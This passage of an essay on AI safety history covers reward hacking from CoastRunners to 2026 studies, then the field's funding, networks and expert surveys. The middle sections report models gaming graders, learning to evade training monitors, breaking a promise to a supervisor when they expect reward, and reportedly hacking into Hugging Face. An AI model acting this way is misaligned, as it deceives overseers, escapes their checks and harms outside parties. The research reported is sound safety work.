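DeepMind (2020) explained the circling as a failure of reward shaping, the practice of giving an agent small rewards on the way to a goal so that it learns faster. These extra rewards can change which behaviour is best, unless the reward for each move equals the value the designers assign to the new position minus the value of the old one (ignoring any discount for later rewards). If the value were distance along the course, a boat that went in a circle would lose on the way back exactly what it gained on the way out. The targets in *CoastRunners* instead give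 points every time the boat circles. However, OpenAI hadn't added these rewards. They were part of the game's own score, and the mistake was to assume that this score measured racing.

Clark and Amodei concluded that people often cannot write down exactly what they want, so they use something easy to measure, which usually works but occasionally goes badly wrong. They suggested letting the agent copy human players, since nearly all of them try to finish, or having people rate its attempts. They thought a very small amount of such feedback might have been enough. They also suggested training an agent on many similar games so that it could guess the goal of a new one, but noted that it could guess wrong. An agent trained on games in which driving off the road loses a few points might conclude that leaving the road does not matter much in other games.

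### The five problems in 2026

As of December 2026, reward hacking and scalable oversight are the most pressing of the five problems, and they have become hard to separate. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) cites developers' own reports that the newest leading models still hack their rewards. One response is to have another AI system monitor the model during training and take away reward when it catches a hack. The monitor is similar to the opponent that Amodei and colleagues proposed, but this training can teach the model to cheat in ways the monitor misses. Hu and colleagues instead confined what the model learned from detected hacks to a separate set of parameters, which they deleted after training. This could also prevent undetected hacks, though they tested it only with small models and simple monitors.

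The models also understand much more about their situation than the boat did. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward hacking from reward-seeking, in which a model works out what would earn a high reward and acts on it. The boat had no concept of a reward, so it hacked its reward without seeking it. A language model might seek reward without hacking it. For example, it might notice that it could pass a programming test by writing in the expected answers, but decide not to because a grader would probably catch it. It would then behave exactly as the designers wanted, but might cheat if it believed that nobody was checking.

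### Measuring what a model does for its grader

Reward-seeking is hard to detect, because a model that wants to please its grader and a model that wants to do what its developers intend behave identically whenever the grader rewards the right thing. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart. The researchers, from the safety organisation Apollo Research and OpenAI, proceeded as follows:

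1. They made two copies of a model.
2. They trained each copy on invented documents about what its grader rewards and what somebody else, such as OpenAI's leadership, prefers. The documents for one copy said the opposite of the documents for the other.
3. They gave both copies the same task and compared their behaviour. The more closely each copy followed its supposed grader, the more reward-seeking the model.

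Telling the model in a prompt what the grader wants would not work as well. A capable model may recognise this as a test and do whatever it thinks the testers hope to see.

They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. In one task, the model had to break an explicit promise to a supervisor to finish its work.

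| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended almost entirely on what it thought would score well. Højmark and colleagues saw a similar but less uniform trend in 14 programming tests, where the supposed preferences were harmless matters of style, such as which quotation marks to use. The model's response to disagreements that did not involve a grader changed much less over the same training, so it is unlikely that the later versions had just become better at following any instruction in the documents.

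The result does not apply to every model. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The two findings are compatible, because this was a course project and Olmo 3 probably had much less of this training than o3. Unlike the o3 versions in the experiment, the finished product had safety training. But such training may not remove reward-seeking, because a model that correctly guesses what the safety graders want will score as well as an honest one.

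### When varied training has a cost

The 2016 paper suggested training on many different kinds of data to prepare a system for changed conditions. *Physics of RL*, a later essay built around a toy mathematical model, hypothesizes that more varied reinforcement learning also makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In a single game, a habit like circling a lagoon earns plenty of reward. Across thousands of different tasks, each such habit helps in only a few, while working out what the grader rewards helps in nearly all of them, so training keeps strengthening it. In the toy model, reward-seeking can be very rare at first and still dominate by the end if the training is varied enough.

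Researchers from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research have begun to make such arguments measurable. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training. The researchers checked it against several training set-ups and models, and hope such measurements will make it possible to test arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative. Even if the hypothesis about varied training is right, developers can't simply make training narrower, because the model would then cope worse with anything new.

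Of the problems in the paper, safe exploration has changed the most since 2016. Amodei and colleagues joked that someone who wants to learn about tigers should buy a book about them rather than a tiger. A language model has already read about many dangers before it takes its first action, so it seldom needs to discover them by accident. But knowing that an action is harmful may not stop a model that expects a reward for it. Meinke cites an incident in which models hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in pursuit of a high reward, although their training had surely never rewarded that particular act. A penalty for side effects might have discouraged them, but it is much harder to define what counts as a change, or as doing nothing, for an agent on the internet than for a robot in a room with a vase.

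## The people, meetings and money that joined these efforts

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had six authors who worked in four places, but three of them already had ties to the Puerto Rico conference or the grants that followed it. Ties like these were normal in such a small field. Ten people are enough to connect DeepMind, OpenAI, FHI, MIRI, both Cambridge centres, the Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy, the foundation that became the field's largest donor.

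| Person | Founded or led | Other connections up to early 2017 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn | CSER and the Future of Life Institute, as co-founder | Gave money to MIRI and FHI; invested in DeepMind and advised it | Beckstead, Timelines Wiki, The Guardian |
| Elon Musk | OpenAI, as co-chair | Pledged $10 million to the Future of Life Institute; invested in DeepMind | Conn, Kumar, Metz and colleagues |
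| Nick Bostrom | FHI | Ran the policy centre that the 2015 grants paid for; led Oxford's part of the Leverhulme Centre | Sandberg, Kumar, CSER |
| Stuart Russell | Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI | Advised MIRI and CSER; won a 2015 grant; led Berkeley's part of the Leverhulme Centre | MIRI, Cambridge Faculty of Philosophy, Kumar, CSER |
| Viktoriya Krakovna | Future of Life Institute, as co-founder | Joined DeepMind | Future of Life Institute, Business Insider |
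| Jan Leike | | Worked at FHI, then DeepMind | Future of Humanity Institute, Business Insider |
| Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh | CSER, as executive director | Managed much of FHI's business; helped to write the Leverhulme proposal | Beckstead, CSER |
| Paul Christiano | | Won a 2015 grant; did contract work for OpenAI | The grant programme's annual report, Amodei and colleagues |
| Dario Amodei | | Advised Open Philanthropy; reviewed proposals for the 2015 grants; moved from Google to OpenAI | GiveWell, Open Philanthropy |
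| Daniel Dewey | | Worked at Google, then FHI; helped to run the 2015 competition; joined Open Philanthropy | Future of Life Institute, Open Philanthropy |

Some researchers joined organizations where they already had collaborators. Leike was at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) when he worked with DeepMind's Laurent Orseau on Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a theory of its environment at random, favoring likelier ones, and acts on it for a while. Their paper won a best student paper prize at a 2016 conference, according to FHI, and Leike joined DeepMind that year.

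Tallinn funded more of these organisations than anyone else did. He gave CSER its first £60,000, paid for the Puerto Rico conference and was among MIRI's larger donors, but these sums were much smaller than Musk's. He later gave more, becoming the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has made grants since 2019. He says his donations funded about $51 million of grants in 2024. He also led the first large investment in Anthropic in 2021, and has continued to back both companies that build advanced AI and charities concerned with its risks.

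### Spending and staff, 2014 to 2016

In AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), Sebastian Farquhar of the Centre for Effective Altruism in Oxford added up the field's spending. He included organisations explicitly trying to reduce existential risk from superintelligence. If only part of an organisation's work qualified, he estimated the share from its list of projects. He left out ordinary computer science that might turn out to be useful and policy work on nearer-term problems.

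Nobody counted researchers the same way each year, so the figures below combine the institutes' own reports for 2014 and 2015 with Farquhar's estimates for the end of 2016.

| Year | Spending | Full-time technical researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.75 million | About 3, at MIRI and FHI (January) |
| 2015 | $3.28 million | About 6, at MIRI and FHI (March) |
| 2016 | $6.56 million | About 11 to 14, at MIRI, DeepMind, OpenAI and Google Brain (December) |

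This comes to $11.6 million over the three years, less than 2 per cent of what Google reportedly paid for DeepMind. MIRI was still the largest technical group at the end of 2016, with seven research fellows. DeepMind had the equivalent of three or four full-time researchers, most of whom had just arrived.

Much of the doubling in 2016 depends on Farquhar's assumption that the winners of the 2015 grants spent none of their awards in 2015, because money takes months to get through a university, and 37 per cent in 2016. If he included all $6.7 million of the awards, the 2016 share is about $2.5 million, or three quarters of the year's growth. The total would then also include work on trading programs and autonomous weapons, which had little to do with existential risk.

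His figures for companies are rougher still. He asked researchers how they and their colleagues spent their time, and assumed each full-time researcher cost $300,000 a year, including computing. He pointed out that a researcher who left a poorly funded non-profit for OpenAI might cost ten times as much as before. Several people made such moves in 2016, so spending probably grew faster than the amount of research. I trust the direction of these numbers, and perhaps their rough size, but not the exact figures.

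By September 2025 roughly 600 people were working full-time on technical AI safety, and another 500 on policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. That estimate starts from a list of about 115 organisations, with the relevant staff of each guessed mostly from its website. It misses many Chinese groups, as well as people in ordinary university departments. A member of Russell's centre said it had about 18 relevant staff, not 10, while someone at the Leverhulme Centre thought perhaps a quarter of its 25 listed staff belonged in the count. Even so, the technical side had grown roughly fortyfold since 2016. Early in 2025 Open Philanthropy offered about $40 million in a single call for technical proposals, six times what Farquhar thought the whole field had spent in 2016.

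### How people came in

Most of the early recruits got involved through reading. Tallinn came across Yudkowsky's essays online in 2009 and arranged to meet him. Christiano, a doctoral student in theoretical computer science, wrote a blog about AI and philanthropy, according to the biographies that the Future of Life Institute gave out in Puerto Rico. Readers of LessWrong and members of the effective altruism movement often went on to attend a workshop and then take an unpaid or temporary job.

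János Kramár, who helped draft the 2015 research priorities, worked at the Future of Life Institute and later at DeepMind. He had degrees in mathematics and statistics, and spent part of the summer of 2010 as a visiting fellow at MIRI's forerunner. After a year in algorithmic trading, he organised two workshops on MIRI's research problems in Boston in 2014, then joined the institute.

The movement also built organisations to recruit people. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity in Oxford, advised graduates to consider AI safety. The Center for Applied Rationality, which grew out of MIRI, ran courses on clear thinking and helped with a summer programme for possible MIRI researchers. The center spent $920,000 in 2015, and Farquhar thought it might account for more than a tenth of AI safety spending in 2017.

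This worked well for finding people who already cared about the problem. It was much worse at reaching good machine learning students who had never heard of LessWrong or didn't like it. The 2015 grants and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* reached some of those students. Training programmes are now much bigger, and expect 2,000 to 2,500 people to complete research fellowships in 2026. But many accept fewer than 3 per cent of applicants, and many take fewer people than they have room for.

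### Why Open Philanthropy chose AI risk

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and ran Open Philanthropy, began as a critic. In 2012 he explained on LessWrong why he would not recommend giving to the Singularity Institute. He doubted it was well suited to its mission and thought it had neglected the possibility of "tool" AI, which would answer questions and leave people to act on the answers.

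His staff kept reading, and mainly wondered why mainstream computer scientists had engaged so little with the arguments. According to GiveWell, they paused the investigation when they learned of the Puerto Rico conference, then attended it. Two months later they made AI risk a priority. Open Philanthropy looked for causes that were important, neglected and open to progress, and AI risk was plainly neglected, given how little MIRI and FHI had to spend.

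Concerns about advanced AI extended beyond Bostrom's arguments. Amodei suggested that it might upset the balance between nuclear powers, and thought this could be among the most serious and least studied dangers. Jacob Steinhardt worried that people might gradually stop understanding the systems that ran their governments and economies. Open Philanthropy's staff also listed reasons for doubt. Loss of control seemed to require an AI that acted as an agent across many subjects, and narrower tools might change the world before anyone built one. An agent might also tamper with its own reward and do nothing else.

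One of the staff's arguments was weaker. They were unsure how many signatories of the 2015 open letter really thought loss of control was a problem worth researching, but they saw reason for concern either way. If many did, the risk deserved to be taken more seriously, and if few did, eminent people had signed without examining the question. But if experts' agreement is evidence of a danger, their indifference should be some evidence against it. Their indifference does support the claim that the subject was neglected, and a donor can reasonably act on that.

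In May 2016 Karnofsky announced that Open Philanthropy would give much more attention to AI risk. He saw at least a 10 per cent chance that "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did, would arrive within 20 years. Peter Thiel seems to have stopped donating in the area after 2015, according to the *Timeline of AI safety*, just as Open Philanthropy began to give heavily. Most of Open Philanthropy's money came from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

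Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016 despite strong reservations about its research. In March 2017 it committed $30 million to OpenAI, and Karnofsky joined the laboratory's board. Open Philanthropy disclosed that two of its technical advisers, Amodei and Christiano, worked at OpenAI and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. It also disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy was right to disclose these ties, but doing so didn't make its assessment of the grant independent.

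### Berkeley and Asilomar

Russell opened the Center for Human-Compatible AI in August 2016 with $5.5 million from Open Philanthropy and smaller grants from the Leverhulme Trust and the Future of Life Institute. It brought in established researchers at Berkeley, Cornell and Michigan. Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan worked on robots, and Tom Griffiths worked on human thinking. Bart Selman, who also joined, had been the main sceptic on the superintelligence panel in Puerto Rico. They shared Russell's aim of building machines that are unsure of their goal.

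The centre made it possible for students to study AI safety for an ordinary doctorate, in a department that leading companies recruit from. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who wrote the off-switch paper as Russell's student, now has his own group at MIT. Rohin Shah, another of the centre's former students, and Dragan both later took senior safety posts at Google DeepMind.

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute held a larger conference at Asilomar, the Californian site where AI researchers had met in 2009 and mostly dismissed the idea of an intelligence explosion. More than a hundred people came and discussed a draft list of principles for AI. The organisers kept only the 23 principles that at least 90 per cent of the participants supported.

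The open letter of 2015 avoided the word "risk" and did not mention extinction. The Asilomar principles, from the same organisers two years later, went further. One principle, endorsed by nine in ten participants, calls for planning against "catastrophic or existential risks" in proportion to their expected impact. Another calls for strict controls on systems that improve themselves, and a third calls for development teams to cooperate so that they do not cut corners on safety.

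The organisers had chosen the participants. Six of the nine people on the main panel about superintelligence (Musk, Bostrom, Russell, Hassabis, Selman and Tallinn) had spoken at the Puerto Rico conference or helped to organise it. The requirement for 90 per cent agreement also favoured principles that hardly anyone could object to. A company could endorse cooperation on safety without agreeing to slow down, and there was no way to enforce the principles.

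### What AI researchers thought

Vincent Müller and Bostrom had surveyed experts on AI's future in 2012 and 2013. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom 2016) reports that the median respondent gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by some time between 2040 and 2050. Respondents put the chance of a bad or extremely bad result at about one in three. But two of the four groups surveyed had attended conferences on the theory of AI and on AGI, and were likely to take the idea seriously.

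Katja Grace, who had worked at MIRI and now ran AI Impacts, led a survey of a more mainstream group of researchers. Between 3 May and 28 June 2016, her team wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published at the two main machine learning conferences of 2015, and 352 (21 per cent) replied. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) defined high-level machine intelligence as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This is a stricter definition than Müller and Bostrom's, which required a machine only to match a typical person in most professions.

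Each respondent gave three estimates, such as the years by which the chance would reach 10, 50 and 90 per cent. Grace's team fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The average gave a 10 per cent chance by 2025 and a 50 per cent chance by 2061, 45 years after the survey. People who had taken their first degrees in Asia expected it in 30 years, while those who had taken them in North America expected it in 74.

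The answers also depended heavily on the wording. When the team asked some respondents when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply, the average answer was 122 years, 77 years longer than for every task. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every job, so many respondents seem to have had no settled view. Respondents also gave later dates when asked for the probability by a given year than when asked for the year matching a given probability.

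The median respondent put the chance that such machines would have an extremely good outcome at 20 per cent, and an extremely bad one, such as human extinction, at 5 per cent. The median estimate for an intelligence explosion, in which machines become vastly better than people at everything within two years of matching them, was 10 per cent. Of the 167 people who answered a question about safety research, 48 per cent wanted society to give it a higher priority and 12 per cent a lower one. With so few answers, the 48 per cent could easily be wrong by 8 points.

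Grace's team repeated the survey in 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, compares the results.

| Survey | People who replied | Even chance of high-level machine intelligence | Median chance of an extremely bad outcome | Want more priority for safety research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 5% | 48% |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 5% | 68% |
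| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 5% | 70% |

The forecast barely changed over six years, then shifted by 13 years in one year, after the release of ChatGPT. The median chance of disaster stayed the same, but the median chance of an extremely good outcome fell by half between 2016 and 2022. Researchers seem to have become less hopeful and more supportive of safety work, but no more afraid of extinction.

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the newest results in the series. Its headline describes advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

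Thomas Dietterich, who had accepted one of the 2015 grants, refused to take part in the 2023 survey. He told Scientific American, for its article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of the questions took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and objected that some asked people to assume that somebody will build high-level machine intelligence. The 5 per cent in the table does depend on that assumption. But the team also asked some people, without that assumption, for the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, and the medians were 5 or 10 per cent.

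People with strong opinions may also have been more likely to reply. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports a response rate of only 15 per cent. In 2016 the team kept the subject out of the invitation and found that people who replied were similar to those who didn't in seniority, citations and country of origin. Grace defends the methods at length in AI Impacts' *FAQ* and thinks critics have underrated them. These checks can't rule out that the two groups had different worries, because nobody can look up the worries of people who didn't answer.

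Other surveys have given lower numbers. A 2019 survey of the same kind of researchers found a median of 2 per cent for an extremely bad outcome. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) criticises the framing of the earlier surveys and reports that only 3 per cent of researchers put existential risk first among their worries. Both results can be true, because someone may think extinction possible and still worry more about misinformation. But a person who really believed there was a 5 per cent chance of everybody dying would surely put it near the top, so many respondents probably wrote down a small, round number for a question they had hardly considered.

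### A few rich donors

The field's dependence on a few people was obvious at the time. Farquhar warned that the grants supporting FHI and the 2015 winners would all end in 2018, and might leave a "funding cliff". When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, its founder's charitable fund stopped paying grants, and AI safety projects that had counted on them had to look for other funding.

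Donors also affect what people study and are willing to say. Musk and Tallinn had invested in AI companies, and Open Philanthropy had close personal ties to OpenAI. In 2016, a researcher who thought nobody should build AGI would have found few funders whose plans did not conflict with that view. The usual reply is that no one else was offering money. That was a good answer at the time, because governments and ordinary science funders had shown little interest and researchers had few alternatives to Musk's money in 2015. It is weaker now that the British and European governments employ people to work on the safety of advanced AI, though those employees are only about a tenth of the 1,100 people in the 2025 count.

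### Present harms and narrow membership

Kate Crawford, then a researcher at Microsoft, made the best-known criticism of the period in *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem*, a New York Times article of June 2016. She argued that fears of superintelligence drew attention from harm AI was already causing. Her examples included software that American courts used to predict reoffending. ProPublica had found that it wrongly labelled black defendants as high-risk about twice as often as white defendants. Crawford suggested that the people most worried about superintelligence were affluent white men, who had less to fear from such systems.

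Nine of the ten people in the table above are men, and nearly all of them worked in Britain or the United States. People notice the dangers that could reach them, so a group this narrow is likely to get its priorities wrong in ways its members can't easily see. The group's makeup doesn't settle whether its beliefs are true, and a superintelligence that nobody could control would endanger the poor too.

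It is harder to establish whether concern about superintelligence took resources from research on discrimination. Work on superintelligence cost $6.56 million in 2016, so it can't have diverted much money, though it got a lot of press. The problems also overlap. Software that predicts arrests because nobody can measure crime is built around a poor substitute for what its designers want, much like a cleaning robot judged by how much bleach it uses. But work on logical uncertainty would not have helped a defendant in Florida, and the institutes most concerned with superintelligence did little about the software used in courts.

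### A community that produces its own evidence

In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, a 2024 paper in First Monday, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied the field's culture by looking at its online forums, careers advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. They argue that effective altruists, longtermists (who give great weight to the distant future) and students of existential risk have merged into one community, whose recruiting and research strengthen each other. Its members carry its assumptions into companies, universities and government.

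Between 2014 and 2016, the same few people kept appearing in references on AI risk. In 2015 Open Philanthropy's staff cited the survey by Müller and Bostrom as evidence that AI might soon match people at most professions. They also pointed readers to a collection of objections to Bostrom's argument, with replies, by Luke Muehlhauser, who had recently left the top job at MIRI to work for GiveWell. Three of the five people behind the 2016 survey had posts at FHI, and AI Impacts had received one of the 2015 grants.

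This doesn't make the evidence false. The 352 researchers who answered the 2016 survey were mostly outsiders, whoever wrote the questions. GiveWell also says that it searched fairly extensively for good arguments against preparing for the risks, including by approaching senior computer scientists, and that its staff found most of what they heard unconvincing. The staff may well have been right, since many of the critics were answering a claim about evil, conscious robots that Bostrom had not made. But they already knew the people whose work they were about to fund, and nobody from outside checked their judgment.
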